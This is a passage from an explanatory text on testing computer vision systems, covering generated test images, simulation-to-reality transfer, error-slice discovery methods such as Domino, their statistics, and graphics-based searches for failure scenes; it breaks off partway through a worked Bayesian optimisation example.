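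Gemini's score shows that even in 2024 some models could nearly match people on this test. All these models are now old, so the results should not be taken to describe current ones. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests a related skill. Nine open-source vision-language models could usually tell that an object had rotated (84.2%), but on two tasks about how far it had turned they scored only 37.1% and 39.2%, where guessing would give 33.3%. People scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern. A model could fail at judging angles and still recognise an overturned bus, so this doesn't settle whether newer models have closed the gap that Ollikka and colleagues found.

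### How many generated tests people accept

Programs can generate many test images, typically by taking an image that the classifier labels correctly and altering it until the label changes. They count the new label as a failure, on the assumption that the alteration did not change the correct label.

Riccio and Tonella checked this assumption for five such programs with 220 people recruited online. Two of them looked at each image and either said what it showed or rejected it. The hardest set contained small, blurry photographs of house numbers. Each program started from images of the digit 5 and produced 100 images that the classifier no longer read as a 5. The last column below is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

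| Program | Images on which both judges agreed | Accepted as house numbers | Still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

Of 500 supposed failures, the judges confirmed only about 114, or 23%. They disagreed on 134 and rejected 70 as not showing a house number at all. The largest group, about 182 images, showed a house number that was no longer a 5. This was clearest with Sinvad, which produces new images with a generative model, a network trained to imitate the training pictures. Most of its images looked like real house numbers, but nearly all of them had turned into another digit, so the classifier's new answer was often correct.

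The results were much better for larger photographs. With pictures of pizza from ImageNet, the judges accepted 60% of Sinvad's images and between 90% and 100% of those from the other programs. At least 83% of the accepted images still showed a pizza. But each program produced only 20 of these images, and the two judges agreed on only half of Sinvad's.

*DILLEMA* (2025), which uses newer image generators to alter existing photographs, reports that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet images kept their label. For driving scenes, people confirmed that the road was still there in 98.9% of cases and the vehicles in every case. They confirmed the pedestrians in 11 of 13 usable answers (84.6%), a sample so small that the true share could be anywhere between about 55% and 98%. The pedestrian check matters most for safety, because a detector that finds nobody in the road is correct if the generator has erased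 the pedestrian.

Checking every image by hand is rarely practical, but a sample is enough to correct the total. *DiffGAN* (2024) had experts judge a sample of the generated images, repeatedly resampled their judgements to get a range for the valid share of the whole set, and multiplied that share by the number of images generated. Any report of "10,000 failures found" should include such an estimate.

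### Whether simulated failures recur on a real road

One design principle of *3DB* (2021), a tool for testing models on computer-drawn scenes, is that the failures it finds should also occur in the physical world. To check whether simulated failures carry over, researchers have to repeat the tests with real equipment.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a real model car with a simulated copy. A neural network steered the one-sixteenth-scale car around an 11-metre track using the camera image. They trained each of three network designs separately for the real and simulated tracks. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

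The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. This made 285 settings, and they ran one lap in each setting on both tracks. They scored every lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for leaving the road for good in the first part of the track.

The real and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of settings. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Requiring identical scores is strict, and a tester may care more about whether a lap that failed in the simulator also failed in reality. The counts in the paper imply that roughly nine out of ten did, but the effects were often severe and the real car left the road in about 72% of all settings, so a high rate was likely anyway.

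Success in the simulator was less reliable. Among 86 settings in which the simulated car stayed on the road, the real car left it in 25, or 29%. Many of these failures were predictable because the network's steering outputs in the simulator had been less certain. Testing on the real track only the less certain half of the 86 settings would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

The results were different for adversarial perturbations. In 36 further settings, the researchers added a fixed pattern, computed to steer the car off course, to the camera images. The simulated car did worse than the real one in 16 settings and never did better. With one of the networks, the car left the simulated road in 8 of 12 settings but never left the real one. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes the pattern less effective. Counting such failures in a simulator would therefore overestimate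 how often they happen on a real road.

These figures come from a toy car on an empty track. The researchers added the disturbances digitally in both the simulated and the real tests, so the experiment doesn't show how a camera copes with real fog. Because they trained separate networks and ran each setting only once per track, some of the disagreement may come from training or chance rather than the simulator.

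Experiments with more realistic set-ups also suggest that the testing method matters. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated test cases with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site. They concluded that simulation can be effective at choosing which cases to run on the track. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, and mixed reality, which combines real and simulated surroundings. Only mixed reality reproduced the system failures seen in real driving.

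None of this gives a transfer rate that a tester could apply to another car or simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* says only that simulated failures may transfer partially. A tester who wants to count simulated failures as real has to retest a sample of them with the actual camera and vehicle.

### When a program decides what is wrong

A large search usually relies on a program to judge which answers are wrong, and that program sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a system errs on 1% of 10,000 random images, and an automatic judge catches all 100 errors but also marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong. That adds 198 false reports, so about two-thirds of the reported failures are false. If developers then cut the system's error rate to 0.1%, the judge reports 10 real errors and about 200 false ones, so the share of false reports rises as the system improves.

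A search makes this worse because it looks for more of whatever the judge marks as an error. If the judge always misreads a certain kind of image, the search may produce a thousand images of that kind. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples in general with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The law applies here because the search optimises for the number of errors that an automatic judge reports.

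*DASH* (2025) describes a search for pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. An object detector judged whether the object was present. When people checked the results, they found pots and faucets in plain view that the detector had missed, and trucks and vans that it did not count as cars. A model that said "yes" to the pot was right, but the search recorded an error. Human labels can be wrong too. *DASH* shows four images from an existing benchmark in which an object is labeled absent but is in the picture.

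Some programs check the image instead of the model's answer. Riccio and Tonella tested two that compress and rebuild each image, on the assumption that images unlike the training pictures will be rebuilt poorly. The programs' results matched the human judges' 78% of the time. Both programs accepted every ImageNet image, including six that both human judges had rejected. On handwritten digits, one program rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore images that people had accepted, largely because the backgrounds were not completely black.

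Neither program checks whether a 5 has turned into a 1. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore used 364 human judges instead of such programs.

An automatic judge can also miss failures if it makes the same mistakes as the system under test. Ollikka and colleagues found that networks' errors resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Five vision networks scored 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet had got right but only 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. As the judge, EfficientNet would have accepted many of the other networks' mistakes. People who check only the reported failures will find the false alarms but not the failures the judge missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the answers it accepted.

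## Finding failures among real photographs

When a vision system fails on an unaltered photograph, the tester knows that the scene existed and that a camera recorded it. The tester must still check whether the label is right and whether the scene belongs to the operating domain. Testers find such failures either by collecting photographs that are hard for models or by searching a labelled collection they already have for groups of images in which errors are concentrated.

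### Keeping the photographs that a model gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 hard photographs:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding classes that overlap, and downloaded photographs that internet users had tagged with those names.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the right class a confidence above 15%, they deleted the photograph.
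3. They allowed at most 15 images of each mix-up, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx.
4. Graduate students went through the rest and picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The classifiers left 8,925 of these, the limit on mix-ups left 1,452, and the students picked 80.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal photographs of these 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, which is unsurprising because the filter had removed nearly every photograph such a network can classify. The scores of networks that weren't used in the filtering are more informative. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best result reported for DeiT, a newer design, was 28.2%. The students estimated their own accuracy at about 90%.

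The photographs also suggested which cues the networks relied on. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from frame to frame between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

These scores are out of date. They come from networks published by 2021, and general-purpose systems such as GPT-6 Astra now beat purpose-built detectors on ordinary tests. Even a very high score on ImageNet-A would reveal little about a current system's weak points, because the photographs show where ResNet-50 was weak. They have also been public for years, so a newer model may have trained on them. Finding where a current system fails requires repeating the procedure with that system as the filter.

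ObjectNet, also from 2019, contains hard photographs that no model selected. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains that ObjectNet's makers had crowd workers take the pictures and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. Controlling the background addresses the complaint about fish that always appear in water.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on both sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A model's accuracy on ObjectNet rose steadily with its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some of ObjectNet's labels may be wrong, but models still did substantially worse on it in a separate check that allowed for this.

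ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Why a filtered set can rank models wrongly

Suppose that models A, B and C each get 1,000 of the same 10,000 photographs wrong. C is closely related to A and shares 800 of its errors, while B shares only 300. A test set of A's errors gives A a score of 0%, C a score of 20% and B a score of 70%, although all three are 90% accurate on the full 10,000.

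Bowman and Dahl make this objection about tests of language models in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). A new model can rank first on a filtered test by making fewer errors than the filtering model or just by making different ones, so developers have a reason to build models that are different but no better. Filtering also removes the examples that the filtering model already handles well, so the test cannot show whether a new model has lost one of those skills.

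Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering changed models' scores on four English-language tasks, using each of 18 models as the filter. Their method trains many simple classifiers on the numbers that the filtering model computes for each example, then deletes the examples that enough of these classifiers get right. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

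The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when it and the filter had started from the same pretrained network. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disagreed about. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reshuffling may be noise, because models that all score close to chance can swap ranks because of a few examples. They do not conclude that testers should stop filtering.

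These results are for text, but the bend that Taori and colleagues found suggests that filtering also affects comparisons between vision models. Hendrycks and colleagues could respond that their photographs caused errors in every kind of network they tried, including DeiT, which has a very different design from ResNet-50. That is good evidence that the networks shared weaknesses, but it doesn't make the ranking fair, because two models can both share most of their errors with the filter while one shares more than the other.

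A tester who knows in advance which models to compare can remove the unfairness by including every photograph that at least one of them gets wrong. In the example, the test set then contains all 1,000 errors of each of the three models, and all three get the same score. A model added later still has an advantage, because the set lacks the errors that only it makes.

Bowman and Dahl suggest another use for adversarial tests: comparing how hard it is to find valid failures of each system. If testers run every system on the same random pool, this is equivalent to comparing ordinary error rates. The comparison provides additional information when testers actively search for failures, with the same effort for each system.

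None of this matters much to someone testing a single system before release, who wants to find that system's own errors. The quickest way is to filter the photographs with the system itself. The next step is to find what the errors have in common.

### How Domino finds an error slice

An error slice is a describable group of images on which a model errs unusually often. Slices are easy to find by counting errors if the images are labelled for the feature that matters, but often they aren't. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and some models had learned to detect the drain. These models often erred on patients without one, and missing an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Hospital records may not include a label for whether a drain is visible.

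Domino looks for such groups without feature labels. One of its examples is a classifier that detects birds in photographs. Most birds in its training photographs were in front of the sky, so it wrongly labels photographs of empty skies as containing birds.

A model called CLIP turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Photographs with similar content get nearby positions. CLIP also places phrases on the same map, so the word "sky" is near photographs of skies.

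**Slice.** Domino then sorts the images into groups that are alike in position, right answer and model answer. It chooses the groups that make the data most probable, where the probability of image i is:

P(i) = Σ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

The sum runs over the groups j. P(j) is the share of images in group j, zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ is the right answer, and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. Domino assumes that the embeddings in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. The setting γ controls how much yᵢ and ŷᵢ affect the grouping. If γ is zero, only appearance matters, and empty skies go into the same group whether or not the classifier reported a bird. With a larger γ, skies where the right answer is "no bird" but the model's answer is "bird" tend to form their own group.

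To describe the group, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, here all photographs without birds. This removes what the whole class has in common and should leave something close to "sky". Domino then returns the best match from a list of thousands of phrases.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests with known slices in photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They produced the slices by making a kind of example rare in training, making two features occur together, or adding wrong labels.

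Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. In about 35% of cases, it also ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first. A much simpler method, which sorts images only by the right answer and the model's answer, did better than Domino on slices caused by features that occur together.

So Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, even though every test contained at least one. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, and recommend running standard tests too.

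### Starting from a description

Domino groups whole images, which suits a classifier better than a detector. A detector may find ten cars in a street photograph but miss the one bicycle because a person is standing in front of it. The relevant group is "bicycles partly hidden by people", and most of the image is unrelated to that group.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the steps, writing the descriptions before forming the groups. A language model lists things that could make the task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Other descriptions come from captions that a VLM writes for parts of the images. The VLM then scores how well each description fits each object, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

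They also built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. The main measure is Precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the detection slices. HiBug2, an earlier method that tries combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "night", scored 0.63.

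The methods differed much more in how many slices they reported. HiBug2 produced 3,666, and an automatic judge found that 36% of them matched a true slice in meaning. GH-ESD produced 102, of which 74% matched. Few developers could look into all 3,666 of HiBug2's slices, about 2,300 of which matched no true slice.

The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect. Its makers replaced every error outside the defined slices with the right answer, so the methods did not have to separate patterns from isolated mistakes.

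Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may be unrelated to why the tested model failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then use only those predictions to choose the class. CB-SLICE changes the predicted features one at a time to find which most affect the chosen class. It then groups the misclassified images by those features and reports the features that define each group.

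Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of birds, faces and pets, and on pairs of handwritten digits. The "purity" columns give the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the true slice.

| Dataset | Domino, Precision@10 | CB-SLICE, Precision@10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
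| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

In the digit test, CB-SLICE also found that the model misread some right-hand 3s as 2s, a failure nobody had planted. But the method needs a concept bottleneck model and good labels for the features, which most deployed systems don't have. It also groups only the errors, so the tester has to go back to the correctly classified images to find a slice's error rate. In the bird test, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water backgrounds, so the background alone did not explain the failures.

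Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, which contains few birds on unusual backgrounds. Precision@10 also makes every method look more useful than it is, because it compares each true slice with only the discovered slice that fits it best. A developer who doesn't know the true slices has to work out which of the discovered ones are worth examining.

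### Slices in chest X-rays

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use the radiologist's report and the metadata stored with an X-ray, such as the direction of view. They trained three classifiers, each with a planted fault. The training data for the collapsed-lung classifier linked medical devices to the diagnosis. The data for the enlarged-heart classifier included very few positive cases viewed from the side, and the data for the classifier of any abnormal finding had wrong labels on 30% of the positive front views.

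They repeated each experiment 100 times. This table gives the average Precision@10 for some of the versions they tried. The last row uses no slices, and its figure is the share of all errors that had the planted feature.

| Data used to form the slices | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
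| No slices | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Slicing helped most with the side views. The metadata were especially useful there because they record the view directly, so a hospital with good records could have found this fault by counting. With wrong labels, slicing the images was no better than looking at all the errors together.

Each test set had 300 X-rays, and the group with the planted fault made up 20% of them. When Liu and colleagues raised that share to 30% in the experiment with wrong labels, every version improved significantly. A rare type of patient would make up far less than 20% of a real collection and would probably be harder to find.

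### Whether chance explains a slice

Suppose that a model errs on 5% of 10,000 test images, and that a tester finds a slice of 80 images with an error rate of 40%. That is 32 errors, where 80 images picked at random would contain about four. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies by chance, is:

√(80 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1.95

The slice is therefore more than 14 standard deviations above the average. The probability of at least 32 errors in 80 random images is about 5 in 10²¹, so chance is not a believable explanation. If the 80 images are a fair sample of their kind, the true error rate for that kind is probably between about 29% and 51%. Even so, the slice contains only 32 of the model's 500 errors, so fixing all 32 would lower the overall error rate from 5% to 4.68%.

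This calculation assumes that the tester looked at one slice, chosen without regard to the errors. HiBug2 produced 3,666. Suppose that a tester examines that many groups and that none has anything to do with the errors. Some will still look bad:

| Errors in the group | Chance for one random group | Expected number among 3,666 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 4.7% | 171 |
| 12 of 80 (15%) | 0.06% | 2 |
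| 32 of 80 (40%) | 5 in 10²¹ | practically 0 |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 2.3% | 83 |

About 171 groups of 80 images would have at least double the overall error rate by chance alone. Smaller groups are more likely to have high error rates by chance. An error rate of 40% in a group of 80 is overwhelming evidence of a real failure, but a search through thousands of groups of five would find dozens with that rate by chance.

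One correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of groups examined. With 3,666 groups, the probability that a group's errors arose by chance must then be below about 0.0014%, which takes at least 15 errors in 80 images. The slice with 32 errors passes easily. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false finds among the reported slices instead of trying to prevent every one. Zhang and colleagues checked a variant of GH-ESD with this procedure, and its results remained stable. Their main version keeps the steepest rise in errors it finds in any stretch of the data, even one as short as five objects, so chance is more likely to affect its results.

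No correction for the number of groups is enough if the algorithm used the errors to form the groups, as Domino and CB-SLICE do, because it is easy to assemble 80 images with 32 errors from a pool that contains 500 errors. The tester has to write down a description of the slice and then measure the error rate on other images that fit it. If the 10,000 images are split at random, the tester can use one half for the search and the other for this check. The second half would contain about 40 images of the slice. If 16 of those were errors, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would still be only about 3 in 10¹¹.

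### Whether people name the right problem

The description of a slice can be wrong even when the slice is real. A developer might see snow in most photographs of missed stop signs and pay to collect more winter driving data, even though the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs that a model trained to recognise everyday objects had classified. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each group, without knowing where it came from, the students wrote down what kind of image they thought the model had trouble with.

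The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
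| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Domino was useful, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from it were wrong.

Descriptions were no more reliable for slices that seemed easy to describe. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for errors. They may pick the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right, so that pizza looks like the cause.

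The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the algorithms. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. The study used 15 students and one model, so the exact percentages could easily differ with other people or models. But it gives developers good reason to check a description on other photographs, or on generated images if they can't find enough real ones, before they spend money acting on it.

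### Situations missing from the pool

A method can find a slice only if someone has collected photographs of it. Hendrycks and colleagues searched the internet because ImageNet's test set was too small. The first filter would have left no photographs for some classes.

Rare situations require far larger pools. If a situation appears in one image in a million, collecting 80 examples, as in the worked slice, would take about 80 million random images. A smaller pool might contain one or two examples, but even if the system failed on both, Domino could not separate them as a group from ordinary mistakes.

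Methods that start from descriptions are slightly less limited by the pool, because a language model can suggest a situation that isn't in it. GH-ESD still needs photographs to confirm the suggestion. For example, one possible slice was cars almost hidden by trees, but there were too few examples to reach a conclusion. A tester can then photograph such cars, as researchers have done with unusual obstacles on roads. This only works for situations that a person or a model has suggested.

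## Searching over scene settings with computer graphics

A tester who has no photograph of a dangerous scene can create an image of one with a graphics program. The program turns a list of scene parameters, such as the positions of the objects, lights and camera, into an image. The correct answer for each image is known because the program used those parameters to place the objects. The tester can also change one parameter and keep the rest of the scene the same. It is hard to choose which of the many possible images to generate.

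### Starting from known hazards

Safety engineers use HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) to list what could go wrong in a complex system such as a chemical plant. They divide the system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Experts then work out what each combination would mean and whether it could do harm.

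Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They split the process into seven parts, including the light sources, the objects, the camera's electronics and the algorithm. Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave them 884 combinations to consider. For example, "no" combined with "object texture" gives a surface so plain that a stereo program cannot match points between its two images. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings.

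Such a checklist can show what a test set lacks. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision and looked for them in three standard test sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, covered the most, but only 76 of them, or 26%.

To check that the listed hazards cause errors, the experts marked them in the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo programs. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error as the whole image. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues ran nine programs on five datasets and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult.

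The results for KITTI were erratic, partly because the laser scanner used to measure the true distances is also unreliable on shiny, transparent and very dark surfaces. A graphics program avoids this problem because it computes the exact distance to every surface, even a pane of glass.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *UnrealStereo*, used a game engine to build four virtual scenes with one hazard each: a shiny television screen, walls and a ceiling without texture, a transparent sliding door, and thin objects such as bamboo and fences. They made the screen shinier, the walls plainer and the door clearer in steps, keeping everything else the same, and viewed each step from ten viewpoints. The table gives the percentage of pixels on which each program's match was off by more than three pixels. The last two columns count only the screen and the walls and ceiling, at the medium and high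 levels of the hazard.

| Stereo program | KITTI, all surfaces | Shiny screen, medium → high | Plain walls, medium → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-CNN | 4.5 | 45.2 → 59.6 | 39.7 → 89.5 |
| CoR | 4.9 | 16.1 → 27.6 | 20.0 → 79.9 |
| SPS-St | 5.1 | 15.3 → 28.5 | 20.9 → 79.8 |
| ELAS | 9.3 | 39.1 → 64.5 | 47.6 → 79.5 |
| DispNetC | 10.7 | 56.7 → 81.5 | 81.0 → 80.9 |

MC-CNN had the best overall score on KITTI, but its error on the very shiny screen was more than twice CoR's. Testing in gradual steps also showed, as a single test would not have, that plainer walls made four of the programs much worse but had no effect on DispNetC, which was already wrong on most of the wall at the medium level.

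Zhang and colleagues marked the shiny regions in two datasets of real photographs, and the results confirmed only part of this. In Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, MC-CNN again did worse than CoR (37.2% against 30.5%). On KITTI's shiny regions it did slightly better (21.2% against 23.4%), so the large gap on the virtual television does not hold for every shiny surface.

### Why a grid works for three factors and not for twelve

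*UnrealStereo* could vary its hazards one at a time because researchers already knew what makes stereo programs fail. If the causes are unknown or act together, the tester has to vary several parameters at once. The obvious way is to test a grid, meaning every combination of a few values of each parameter. With k values for each of d parameters, a grid requires kᵈ images.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, report a graphics program that draws about 870 simple scenes a second on one graphics card. At that speed, a grid takes:

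| Values per parameter | 3 parameters | 12 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 images, about 1 second | 10¹² images, about 36 years |
| 20 | 8,000 images, about 9 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁵ images, about 149,000 years |

Using fewer values for each factor makes the grid small enough to run but leaves wide gaps. The virtual sofa's detection score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 on a small grid that varied only the camera's height and its direction, with directions 45 degrees apart. At the middle height, the scores from three neighbouring directions were 1.0, 0.588 and 1.0. A grid with steps of 90 degrees could have included both perfect scores and missed the drop between them.

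### Random poses of a school bus

Random search chooses scene parameters at random instead of covering the whole space. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this with 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They varied six parameters, three for the object's rotation and three for its position.

They first checked that the rendered images were good enough. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 83.23% of the renderings that showed objects from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's own photographs. When the objects were in random poses, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

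This number depends heavily on the poses tested. The objects could be in any orientation and at a wide range of distances from the camera, and most of the correct answers came when they were close. Extending the range to greater distances would probably have lowered the score without any change in the network. Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misclassified images as recognisable to people. Rotation does little to excuse the network's errors, though, since people recognised rotated objects almost perfectly when Ollikka and colleagues tested them without a time limit.

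Next, they took poses that the network got right and changed one parameter at a time. Typically, a turn of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels was enough to cause an error.

The errors also seemed to carry over to other networks. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the images that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this is almost no evidence of whether the two networks share particular weaknesses. The result for YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. It was wrong on 75.5% of the images for the 13 objects it had been trained to detect.

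Alcorn and colleagues then tested whether a more directed search would do better than random search. For each object they picked wrong labels, such as "fireboat" for a fire truck, and looked for poses that produced them. Random search reached the chosen label in 78% of attempts. The directed method changed each parameter slightly, measured the effect and moved in the most promising direction. It reached the label in 92% of attempts, but each step used 18 images to work out the direction, while a random guess used one, so part of the advantage may come from drawing more images.

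Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects did little to help it recognize other objects from the same classes. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven others.

### How the adversarial examiner works

Random search learns nothing from its results. If a school bus is misread from below, the next random pose is no more likely to show it from below. Shu and colleagues' adversarial examiner uses each result to choose the next test. Their score is:

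E = (1/N) · Σ max L(f(g(zᵢ, s)), yᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th object, such as a particular lamp, and yᵢ is its correct name. The scene settings s include the lighting and camera position. The graphics program g draws the object with those settings, and f and L are the model and the loss, as before. For each object, the examiner takes the maximum loss over all allowed settings, then averages these maxima over the N objects.

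The score therefore lies between the average case and the worst case. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, E is the share of objects that the model gets wrong under at least one allowed setting. A model that fails only on one strange lamp does better than a model that fails on every object from some angle, although a single worst-case score would rate them equal. The allowed settings must be ones under which a person would still give the object the same name.

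No formula gives the maximum, so the examiner searches for it:

1. Choose an object.
2. Propose settings for the scene.
3. Draw the image, run the model on it and record the loss.
4. Use the loss to update the rule that proposes settings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Shu and colleagues tried two rules for proposing settings, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning.

**Bayesian optimisation** builds a rough map of the loss from the tests so far. The map is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted loss, μ(s), and an uncertainty, σ(s). Settings close to a tested one get a similar prediction and a small uncertainty. The next test is the setting with the highest value of:

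a(s) = μ(s) + κ · σ(s)

The tester chooses the number κ, and a larger κ makes the search run more tests on unexplored settings and fewer near failures it has already found. This method can find failures in few tests, but updating the map takes longer as results accumulate.

**Reinforcement learning** keeps no map. A small neural network called an LSTM, which produces sequences one item at a time, picks a value for the lamp's brightness, then for the next factor, and so on, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. It starts with little preference for any value. After each batch of images, the training procedure shifts the LSTM's weights in the direction:

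(1/B) · Σ R_b · ∇log P(s_b)

B is the number of images in the batch, R_b is the loss on image b, and ∇log P(s_b) is the direction that would make that image's settings more likely. The update gives the most weight to settings with a high loss, so the LSTM gradually proposes more scenes like them. The computation per step doesn't grow as the search goes on, but the method usually needs many more images.

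### A two-factor search by hand

A simplified version of Bayesian optimisation is easy to follow on paper. In this example, a tester can place the camera at five heights and set five levels of light, which gives 25 settings. The loss is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the right name. The table shows the loss for each setting, but the tester doesn't know these losses in advance.

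| Camera | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 | Light 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight above | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Half above | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Level | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Half below | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Straight below | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

One formula can stand in for both the prediction and the uncertainty. If the nearest tested setting is d steps away in the table and had a loss of ℓ, an untested setting scores:

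0.5 + (ℓ − 0.5) / 2ᵈ

A setting far from every test gets a score of about 0.5. The score is higher next to a failure and lower next to a success. If several tests are equally near a setting, the tester averages their losses. It chooses at random between settings with equal scores.

| Test | Setting | Score before the test | Loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level, light 3 | (start in the middle) | 0.10 |
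| 2 | Straight below, light 1 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
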